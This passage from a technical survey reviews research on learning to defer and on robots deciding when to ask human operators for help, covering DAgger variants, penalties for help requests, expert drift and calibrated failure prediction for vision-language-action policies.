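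The differences between methods shrink when the experts' answers come from real people. CIFAR-10H contains about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and Montreuil and colleagues drew 5, 10 or 20 of these per image to serve as the experts' answers. The classifier alone was right on 89% of images, the one-vs-all system on 95.5% to 96.0%, and their system on 96.2%, so most of the gain came from asking people rather than from the choice of method.

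### Buying fewer answers

Standard training needs every expert's answer on every example. For a robot, that could mean asking each operator to judge thousands of recorded scenes.

Mozannar and Sontag had already tried filling in missing human labels. They used human labels for only 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, drawing one at random for each image to imitate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. They trained a model on these labels to predict when people err, then used its predictions in place of the missing human labels for the 50,000 training images. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time and handled 52% of images by itself. The approach with separately trained confidences handled 79% by itself but was right only 95.1% of the time, no better than the annotator alone.

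*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for choosing which expert answers to buy. The algorithm keeps a set of deferral rules still plausible given the data so far. For each new example, it picks an expert at random and buys that expert's answer with a probability that depends on how much the plausible rules disagree. It gives more weight to answers that were less likely to be selected, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

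After $T$ examples, with high probability, the learned rule's surrogate loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If some candidate fits the data perfectly, the expected number of expert queries grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas the standard method queries each expert $T$ times. This second result assumes that at least one expert is right on every example, which is doubtful for the rare scenes that a robot most needs help with. In experiments, the method matched the usual accuracy with less than 40% of the usual queries.

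### Experts who come, go and get tired

A deployed system rarely gets feedback on every option, even after a decision. If it handles a case itself, it gets no record of what the person would have done. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that learns as it works and gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. The pool of experts can change from one case to the next.

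Regret is the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over $T$ cases, the expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ under a further condition on the scores. Halving the average extra loss per case takes up to eight times as many cases under the first bound and up to four times as many under the second. The proof covers linear scoring rules that fit the surrogate as well as any rule could at each input. Cases may arrive in any order, but the right answer to a given case must follow fixed probabilities.

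The system must sometimes choose at random so that it learns about options it would otherwise neglect. Random choices do little harm when the system is working with photographs, but it would be indefensible to let a car occasionally drive on when its own best estimate favored handing over control. This kind of learning should therefore be done in a simulator.

Experts' accuracy also changes during a working day. In a study cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the expert's probability of being right depend on time, $\alpha_t(x)$, and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. One version of their system estimates $\alpha_t$ with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether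 the expert's latest known answer was right.

The researchers tested the system on three CIFAR-10H annotators who had each labelled 200 images and whose accuracy drifted as they worked. They first trained the system with a simulated expert that followed the annotator's accuracy over time, and then replayed the annotator's real answers in order. The system was more accurate than one that ignored time by 3.8 percentage points for the first annotator (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0) and 1.8 points for the second (0.5 to 3.3). The gain of 0.8 points for the third was too small to distinguish from chance.

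The test overstates the method's performance because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the training data already showed when each annotator would tire. In the simulations, withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit there also came from the known pattern. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern. But a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no feedback, so it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check for recovery.

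### From photographs to machines that move

Mao extends learning to defer so that it covers continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, using a loss that measures the distance from the correct value. The theory works with this loss, but distance is a poor measure of driving because driving, unlike labeling a photograph, can have more than one correct answer. A driver can pass a box in the road on either side, but a path halfway between those two would hit the box.

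Recordings of human driving also pose a problem because they show people who were already at the wheel and following the traffic. A model trained on them estimates $\alpha(x)$ for an attentive driver, but a takeover request may reach someone who was reading. In the earlier example, a rule trained only on attentive drivers would hand control to an unprepared one, and the expected cost would be more than twice that of stopping.

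The time-dependent rule offers a partial fix. Mou and colleagues note that its second input could describe the expert's current state instead of the time. In a car, this input could be what the cabin camera shows about the driver. To learn from it, the model would need many examples of distracted people taking over, which researchers can collect safely only in a simulator or on a test track.

Most of the proofs also treat cases as independent draws, each with its own decision. A car that decides ten times a second and wrongly defers once in a thousand decisions would hand over control every 100 seconds on average. Verma and Nalisnick describe a car that gives up control on a winding stretch and takes it back on the straight, and the loss wouldn't prevent it from doing so at every bend. The loss also overcounts interruptions. If the person drives for five minutes, it adds the penalty $c$ for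 each of 3,000 decisions, though the car interrupted them only once.

Finally, the theory assumes that a decision has no effect on the next case. Even Dang and colleagues, who allow cases in any order, require the sequence to be fixed in advance. The cascades of classifiers that Liu and colleagues study account for later stages, but consulting another classifier never changes the right answer, whereas a robot's movements do. Suppose a robot pushes its arm into a crowded shelf, gets it wedged behind a jar and only then calls the operator, who breaks the jar. The deferral loss counts that failure as the operator's. Training on such records would lower the estimate of the operator's skill and make the robot less likely to call, even though it should have called earlier.

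## How does a robot learn when to call for help during a task?

The arm got wedged behind the jar through a series of movements, and each one changed the problem the robot faced next. A robot that learns by copying people has this difficulty even before anyone adds a rule for calling for help.

### How small errors build up

In the simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates a task by steering the robot. A network then learns to output the person's action for each recorded camera image or set of joint angles. The demonstrations cover only situations that a competent person gets into, so a small error puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another error and end up somewhere even less familiar.

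Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at each step of straying from the situations in its training data. If it always recovers by the next step, it spends about one step of a 100-step task off course. If it never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the time off course.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this problem in 2011 with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. An expert labels every situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken. The robot trains again on the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. The training data then includes situations caused by the robot's own mistakes, along with actions for recovering from them.

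Labelling every situation takes a lot of an expert's time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is also hard to do well, because people struggle to judge the right action in an odd situation without controlling the robot themselves. Many later methods therefore let a person take control for several steps in a row and record the person's actions.

### Who decides when the person steps in

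In human-gated methods, such as HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot, takes control when they see trouble, and gives it back when the trouble is over. The robot therefore needs no rule for when to ask for help. But the person has to watch constantly, which Bainbridge warned people cannot do for long, and has to guess how the robot will behave once it has control again.

In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to ask, so the person can do other work in the meantime. Each request then interrupts that work. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

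$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $D$ is the number of actions the person performs, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each give a burden of $20L + 20$. Two interventions of ten actions each give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, for the same amount of steering.

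SafeDAgger, a robot-gated method from 2017, does badly on this measure. It trains a second network to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. The robot hands over control when the network predicts a disagreement and takes it back as soon as the network predicts agreement. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

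LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's test for when to ask for help but makes it harder for the robot to take control back. While the person is steering, the robot can compare its own proposed action with the person's, so it no longer needs to predict the difference. It resumes control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents frequent switching, as it does in a thermostat. During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions so that the recordings cover more situations around the one that caused the request.

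On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. A trained program stood in for the person. But LazyDAgger's interventions are longer, so its total burden on the person is not always lower. On the third task, the burden was lower than SafeDAgger's only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues also tested both rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, with a person available to help. In ten trials per rule, the robot succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger's and twice with SafeDAgger's. With LazyDAgger's rule, control switched less often (21 times versus 53), but the person performed more actions (43 versus 34). Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when its action differed greatly from what the person would have done.

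### ThriftyDAgger

Predicted disagreement with a person is also a doubtful reason for a robot to ask for help. A gripper crossing empty space can take many different paths without harm, but a small deviation matters when it closes on a cup. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), from the same Berkeley laboratory, therefore has the robot ask when its situation is novel or when it is likely to fail from there. The user sets a target rate $\alpha$ for requests, such as 1% of time steps.

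1. A person demonstrates the task, and five networks each learn from a different random sample of the demonstrations. The novelty of a situation is the variance of the five proposed actions.
2. The robot attempts the task alone. From these attempts and the demonstrations, another network learns $Q$, roughly the chance that the robot will reach its goal from a given situation. Risk is $1 - Q$.
3. The algorithm sets the two thresholds for asking so that a share $\alpha$ of the situations the robot has already visited lies above each one.
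4. At every step under its own control, the robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
5. While the person steers, the algorithm records their actions. The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past situations.
6. After each attempt, the algorithm resets the thresholds, retrains the robot on the person's actions, and updates $Q$ with the data from both.

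The network learns $Q$ backwards from the outcome. Its target is 1 in a goal situation, and otherwise slightly less than the value of $Q$ at the next step. A low chance of success at one step therefore lowers $Q$ at the steps that led to it. If the robot has repeatedly wedged its arm behind jars, the risk should already be high as the arm enters the shelf, when a person can still help easily.

The algorithm applies the target rate separately to its novelty and risk tests, so the robot can ask for help about twice as often as the user intended. In a simulated task with a 1% target, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at a further 0.79%. The target also doesn't limit how often the robot fails. The thresholds depend only on how a situation ranks among those the robot has seen, so a poor robot and an excellent one would ask about equally often.

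The simulated task was to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger, and 24 for both SafeDAgger and behaviour cloning. Part of this gain may come from extra data, since people performed 6,840 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 4,392 for HG-DAgger, counting demonstrations. But data alone don't explain it, because a version without the novelty test used 5,242 human actions and succeeded only 49 times. On a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52 times and HG-DAgger 56.

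In a user study, ten people each helped three simulated robots with the ring task under all four methods. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots.

| Method | Interventions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
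| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt that the robot kept asking for help in very similar situations. Hoque and colleagues got more rings placed when the robots chose when to get help than when people did, although one person watching three robots is a hard test for a human-gated method.

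While a person was helping, the simulated robot stood still until they pressed a key, so these results don't carry over directly to a moving car.

### Asking as an action with a penalty

ThriftyDAgger uses hand-chosen tests to decide when the robot should ask for help. A robot can instead learn when to ask through reinforcement learning, where it tries different behaviours and learns which earn the most reward. Asking for help is then one of the actions it can take, and each request carries a penalty.

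*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) adds the option to ask for help to an existing program that searches simulated homes for objects. It leaves the program unchanged and trains a small network to read the program's internal state and, at each step, give control either to the program or to an expert. The penalty is 10 for failing to find the object, 1 for the first request, and 0.01 for each step the expert takes. The first request therefore carries the same penalty as 100 expert steps, which discourages interruptions but lets the expert stay in control once called.

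The program found 52% of the objects alone and 86% when the expert took 13% of the steps. With a setting that allowed the expert 17% of the steps, success exceeded 92%, whereas handing over at random moments required 41% of the steps to get above 90%. In these tests the expert was a route planner that had access to the map. When 11 people took its place in 131 searches, success was 82%, compared with 88% for the planner and 56% without help. People often ended the search with the object in sight but more than a metre away, which counted as a failure.

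These penalties determine what the network can learn. A search with help used about 17 expert steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.17 = 1.17. With a failure penalty of 10, asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 12 percentage points; with a failure penalty of 30, 4 points are enough. If the failure penalty is only 1, a request for a single expert step has a larger penalty than failing, so a network trained with these values should never ask, even when the robot is certain to fail.

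A fixed penalty on requests can therefore teach a robot to ask too seldom if the penalty for failure is too low. In the earlier example with three options, a failure was 50 times as bad as a request, so asking was justified if it reduced the risk of failure by 2 percentage points. Ask4Help's ratio of ten to one may suit a search for a television remote, but it would be far too low for a robot carrying boiling water. Rare hazards cause the same problem less visibly, because a penalty affects training only when the failure occurs. If the water never spills in the simulator, the effective penalty for spilling it is zero.

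Removing the penalty on requests doesn't solve the problem either. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) note that an agent with a flawless expert then learns to call the expert all the time. Singh and colleagues trained a single network on failure penalties from 1 to 30, with the current penalty as an input, so a user can make the robot ask more or less often without retraining it. But their network can't learn from the help it receives, so it may ask repeatedly from the same place.

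### Clarifying questions

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model to ask questions. In the simulated task, *Ask-to-Act*, a user says something like "bring the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to find out which one they want. At each step, the model either chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an object, or asks about an object's appearance, place or size. A language model with access to the right answer replies yes or no.

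The robot earns rewards for finishing the task, for completing intermediate steps and for asking questions that narrow down the choice. It loses reward for each time step and for each question beyond a set limit. Another language model, given a full description of the simulated home, determined in advance which intermediate steps and questions to reward.

In new homes, the robot succeeded 89.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the same model trained only to copy successful examples. With harder ambiguities than those in training, the success rates were 65.2% and 34.1%. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only final success, the robot never completed the task, presumably because it so rarely found the right sequence of questions and actions by chance. Rewarding the intermediate steps as well, but not the questions, raised success in new homes to only 34.9%.

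In new homes, the trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary, and robots allowed to ask more questions succeeded more often. Rewarding useful questions during training would also be difficult outside a simulator, because someone would have to know both the whole scene and what the user has in mind.

### Asking without a reward

Researchers at Columbia University's ROAM Lab have tried to avoid both the penalties and the need for an expert during training. In their first method, from Singi and colleagues, a simulated robot learns how much its total reward from each grid position varies, and asks for help where the variance is high. It therefore asks next to traps, where it could either succeed or fail, but it would not ask where it is certain to fail. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a robot with chance $p$ of success has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest when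 $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 0%.

The lab's newer method does not use reinforcement learning and sets no penalty for requests. It works with diffusion policies, which start from a random movement and repeatedly remove predicted noise until a usable movement remains. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, sample many positions around the robot's gripper and compute the correction that the policy would make from each. The result is a field of arrows. If the arrows agree, the policy has a clear target. If they form groups that point in different directions, or scatter widely within a group, the policy is uncertain. The robot's score is

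$$U = D + \alpha V,$$

where $D$ measures how far the average directions of the groups diverge, $V$ is the spread within groups and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The robot asks when $U$ exceeds the level that 5% of validation cases exceed. The operator then steers for a few steps, until the score drops again.

*Uncertainty Comes Free* (2026), a paper for the robotics conference ICRA, describes a simulated task in which a robot had to open one of three drawers. The training data showed it opening each drawer equally often, and nothing indicated which one the user wanted. The robot asked for help when it had to choose, then finished alone once the operator had nudged it towards a drawer. To succeed every time, it needed 8.0 steps of help on average, compared with 17.2 for the ThriftyDAgger method. For stacking cups, where one cup hides the other from the cameras, it needed 5.4 steps, compared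 with 21.2 for ThriftyDAgger. On four tasks with a real robot, operators steered for about 8% of the time steps, and the robot again succeeded every time.

The drawer task also shows that the method can be inefficient, because an operator had to steer the robot by keyboard to convey which drawer to open when one word would have been enough. The robot cannot determine from a single score which kind of help to request. The method also assumes that help always works.

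### Predicting whether help will help

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The robot explores tunnels and other difficult terrain while a remote operator watches a map and can place waypoints. An inexperienced operator may place a waypoint that gets the robot no further, so the robot learns to predict how much progress it will make alone, which the researchers call autonomy, and how much it will make after an intervention, which they call helpfulness. Learning to defer similarly compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's.

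The researchers took training data from 134 simulated missions with operators and extended it with simulated interventions. A single network takes in the last 100 time steps of the robot's speed, progress and surroundings. It outputs the two predictions, along with a value for asking for help and a value for carrying on. The robot takes the action with the higher value. The two predictions do not directly affect this choice, but training the network to make them improves the internal representation it uses to compute the values.

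The reward has no flat penalty for asking. At each step the robot gains 1 if it has explored new ground and loses 1 if it hasn't. If it asks, the operator helps and the explored area grows by $\Delta$, the reward is

$$1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

which is always more than 6. The robot loses 1 if the help leads nowhere. If nobody responds, it gains 1 for having asked while truly stuck and loses 1 if it gets going again by itself. A justified request is thus never punished for being a request, which avoids the main danger of a fixed penalty.

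The formula could still reward unnecessary requests for help, because it counts any progress after an intervention, including progress the robot would have made anyway. To check whether the interventions helped, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without them. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0).

They compared the learned policy with three others in simulation. The first used fixed thresholds and raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10. The second asked for help whenever predicted autonomy was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. The third, LinUCB, learned from the same data and rewards but based each choice only on its immediate reward. The table gives the area explored, in square metres, with simulated operators who behaved like experts or novices and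 always responded at once.

| Policy | Expert operator | Novice operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Thresholds on the two predictions | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 |
| Learned, without the two predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Learned, with autonomy only | 224.5 | 215.9 |
| Learned, with helpfulness only | 226.7 | 203.8 |
| Learned, with both | 232.0 | 217.0 |

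Without the two predictions, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than LinUCB, so planning ahead alone did not produce the gain. With novices, predicting autonomy accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This is a little surprising, since the main reason to predict helpfulness is that some operators give poor help.

In the physical study, 20 people, most of them novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. During every session, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

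| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Perceived workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with fixed thresholds and sent 37% fewer alerts. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire significantly lower than with fixed thresholds or no alerts. Having no alerts was the most tiring, because people had to keep checking the robot while sorting photographs. Recovery time did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

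Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed thresholds scored slightly higher on trust because they react to things a person can see, such as the robot standing still. A policy that triggers alerts at better moments may be harder for the operator to understand.

The study doesn't show how much of the benefit requires reinforcement learning, because participants tried only the fixed thresholds and the full policy, not the simple rule based on the two predictions. In simulation, that rule achieved more than half of the full policy's improvement over the fixed thresholds, so an engineer with little data might reasonably start with it.

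### Turning interventions into training data

Each intervention also records what a person did in a situation the robot found difficult. He and colleagues used such recordings to retrain a real robot that had to lift unfamiliar objects. Half of each training batch came from the operator's interventions and half from the original demonstrations, so that the robot would keep its old skills. Its success rate without help rose from 16% to 63% after 80 recorded actions. With 132 actions from complete new demonstrations instead, it reached only 31%, because much of that data showed movements the robot could already perform.

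The person doesn't have to be present during the task. *VR-DAgger* (2026) describes a system that reviews failed attempts, finds the three moments when the policy was most uncertain, and shows each to a person as a short clip to correct, so nobody has to watch the whole attempt.

Data gathered this way lack corrections for mistakes the robot fails to notice, because it doesn't ask for help with them. LazyDAgger's two failures with the cloth are an example. In an experiment from *Diff-DAgger* (2024), one robot asked for help when the charger it was plugging in slipped. Another, which used disagreement among several networks to decide when to ask, made no progress and never asked. It received a correction only because a time limit brought in the expert after 25 seconds.

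Time limits and reviews of failed attempts catch some of these cases. The threshold for asking can also adapt as feedback arrives. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), the robot asked more often while its policy was still weak. But even VR-DAgger uses the policy's own uncertainty to find moments worth correcting. If the robot was confident when it made the decisive mistake, the person may see three clips of harmless hesitation but not the mistake.

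## How can a robot estimate whether it is about to fail?

A robot that is confident when it makes its decisive mistake won't ask for help. To ask in time, it needs an estimate of its chance of success that falls when something goes wrong. Let $h_t$ be everything the robot has observed and done up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The quantity to estimate is

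$$f(h_t) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

assuming that the robot carries on alone with its current policy. In the earlier example with three options, the robot's own risk of failure $p$ is therefore $1 - f(h_t)$. The estimate should change during the attempt, for example by dropping when a cup slips and rising again once the gripper holds it.

### Confidence in a movement and in the task

Many policies already assign a probability to their next movement, but it can have little to do with whether the task succeeds. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which the first action secures success and the policy then picks one of two actions at random. The policy is only 50% sure of its second action, yet it succeeds every time. Similarly, if the people who demonstrated a task opened and closed the gripper at random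 while moving it through empty space, the policy will be unsure what to do with the gripper there, although the choice makes no difference.

The opposite case, in which a robot is confident while failing, is more dangerous. After a missed grasp, a robot may carry on to the shelf with an empty gripper, confident in each movement because its training demonstrations contain many like it. In tests from *SAFE* (2025), a VLA called OpenVLA failed to grasp an object but still went through the motions of putting it down.

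### Calibration and discrimination

A robot's estimates of its chance of success are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the attempts it rates at 80% succeed. They discriminate well if failed attempts get lower estimates than successful ones. Estimates can have one of these properties without the other.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups attempts with similar estimates. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ attempts, with average estimate $\bar f_k$ and actual success rate $\bar y_k$, then

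$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\big|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate $f_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2$, and depends on both calibration and discrimination. The AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, which is 50% for random guessing.

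Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and 70 succeed. One estimator always reports a 70% chance of success. Another reports 95% in 60 attempts, of which 54 succeed, and 50% in the other 40, of which 16 succeed. The second estimator's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Its Brier score is (54 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95² + 40 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.156.

| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
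| Always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 50% |
| 95% or 50% | 0.07 | 0.156 | 79% |
| Corrected to 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.150 | 79% |

The constant estimate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask, because it is always on the same side of any given threshold. The robot would ask in every attempt or in none. The other estimator has a worse ECE, but with it the robot could ask in 40 attempts and catch 24 of the 30 failures.

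The bottom row shows what happens if an engineer checks past attempts and replaces 95% with 90% and 50% with 40%. The ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays the same because the attempts are still in the same order. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split the Brier score along these lines:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\eta)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(1-\eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the actual success rate among attempts with the same estimate. In the example, the two terms are 0.006 and 0.150, and the correction removes only the 0.006. Reducing the rest requires a better signal.

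*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA that succeeded in about nine out of ten simulated attempts. Always reporting the average success rate gave the lowest ECE of the four methods compared, 0.017, but an AUROC of only 50%. The paper's own method had a higher ECE, 0.062, but is more useful because its AUROC was 88%.

### What each signal misses

*SAFE* compares several warning signals on three VLAs controlling simulated robot arms. The researchers held back some tasks to test how well each signal works on unfamiliar ones. The table gives average AUROCs. Some signals aren't available for every policy, so each average covers two to four combinations of policy and benchmark, and small differences mean little.

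| Signal | Combinations | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (best version) | 2 | 56% | 62% |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 4 | 71% | 71% |
| Agreement between successive plans | 3 | 74% | 74% |
| Distance from past attempts | 4 | 81% | 74% |
| Small network reading internal activations | 4 | 81% | 78% |

Some VLAs choose movements the way a language model chooses words, as a series of tokens, each with a probability. These probabilities are available without extra computation, but they measure confidence in the movement rather than in the task's success. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues treated OpenVLA's average token probability as its chance of success on new tasks, the Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Policies such as $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, which turn random noise into a continuous movement, have no token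 probabilities.

With those policies, a robot can sample several movements from the same camera image and measure how much they differ. But the movements may differ only because there are several good routes, and they may agree because the policy makes the same mistake every time. Generating ten actions instead of one also made $\pi_0$ 1.5 times slower and another VLA, $\pi_0$-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

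Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, such as ThriftyDAgger's five, comes closer to measuring what the policy doesn't know. Networks trained on different samples tend to agree where the data make the right action clear and differ elsewhere. However, they can all make the same mistake if their data are missing the same situations, and training several copies of a large VLA takes a lot of compute. Disagreement also predicts error less well further into the future. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies networks that predict the consequences of a robot's actions, and reports a rank correlation between disagreement and actual error of 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 fifteen steps ahead.

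Measuring distance from the training data identifies unfamiliar situations, but robots often succeed in them. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a novelty detector on 12 sets of altered tasks, and its AUROC ranged from 54% to 97%. Because the detector responds only to novelty, it can also miss failures in familiar surroundings.

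A network can learn which patterns in the policy's internal activations accompany failure, but it needs examples of failure to learn from. So, usually, does a learned value function, which estimates the chance of success directly from the outcomes of past attempts. A value function is also specific to one policy, so retraining the policy can make it out of date.

### Learning from failed attempts

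The detector in *SAFE* reads the activations in the last layer of the vision-language-action model (VLA) before the model outputs a movement. A network of one or two layers turns these activations into a risk score in less than a millisecond per step. The detector learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks, with one label for each whole attempt.

The researchers also recorded a Franka robot arm doing 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues analysed these recordings and found that the detector's AUROC was 79% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones.

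With one label per attempt, every step of a failed attempt counts as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. Temporal-difference calibration, the method that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues propose, avoids this. Much like ThriftyDAgger, it trains the estimate at each step to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome $y$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2.$$

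Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that, when success is the only reward, the estimate with the lowest Brier score at each step is the policy's value function. This lets engineers use reinforcement learning methods to calibrate a robot's confidence.

The new training method improved a detector from *SAFE* that carries information forward from earlier steps. On new simulated tasks with $\pi_0$, the Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.097 and the AUROC rose from 65% to 83%. On new tasks with the Franka arm, the Brier score fell from 0.288 to 0.215 and the AUROC rose from 57% to 68%. With a simpler detector on the same Franka tasks, the Brier score improved from 0.248 to 0.229 but the AUROC dropped from 59% to 51%, so a better Brier score doesn't guarantee more useful alarms.

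Token probabilities also contain more information than their average captures. A network trained with this method on the sequence of OpenVLA's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 73% on new tasks, compared with 48% for the raw average. This is useful when a commercial model doesn't expose its internal activations.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) found in *INSIGHT* that sequences of token uncertainties work better than a single score. They used an xArm7 robot arm in a toy kitchen and compared labels for every step with labels for whole attempts. An expert made the step labels by marking each step where the robot's action did not advance the task.

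On familiar tasks, the network trained on step labels agreed with the expert at 89% of steps. Its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for training on whole attempts and 0.45 for a threshold on uncertainty. F1 combines recall, the share of needed requests that were made, with precision, the share of requests made that were needed.

Step labels also led to earlier requests. In failed attempts of about 15 steps, the robot made its first request at step 5.6 on average, compared with step 7.9 with the network trained on whole attempts. But it made more requests in successful attempts, averaging 0.71 per attempt compared with 0.12. Labelling every step takes an expert's time, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective.

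*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrains the policy so that its token confidence helps predict failure. Each training pair combines a moment from a successful attempt with a moment about equally far through a failed attempt at the same task. Training raises the policy's confidence in the successful attempt relative to the failed one. On 100 held-out starting positions, the AUROC rose from 45% to 74%, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%.

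A linear readout of the unchanged policy reached an AUROC of 64%. The 95% interval for the difference from the retrained policy runs from −1 to +20 percentage points, so the test doesn't establish that retraining is better. The readout seems the safer choice for now because it cannot make the robot worse at its task.

### Learning mostly from successes

Failures on a physical robot are slow to collect and can break equipment, so several methods rely mainly on successful runs. VLAConf estimates how often the robot's current situation occurred in successful demonstrations. It gives every recorded moment a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list. The network can memorise the list for a situation that occurs once, but if a situation occurs $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, whose mean square is about $1/n$. A large output therefore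 indicates an unfamiliar situation.

The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. A formula then converts the network's output into a probability, using two adjustable numbers fitted to a smaller set of successes and failures.

Huang and colleagues tested whether VLAConf helps a robot choose when to call an expert program for a short stretch. With help in 10% of 300 simulated attempts, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Calling at a fixed moment gave 91.0% and calling in randomly chosen attempts gave 89.7%, each with help in 9% of attempts. But with help in about 30% of attempts, calling at a fixed moment gave 94.0% and VLAConf gave 92.0%. Huang and colleagues also chose which attempts would get help after seeing their full recordings, which a working robot can't do.

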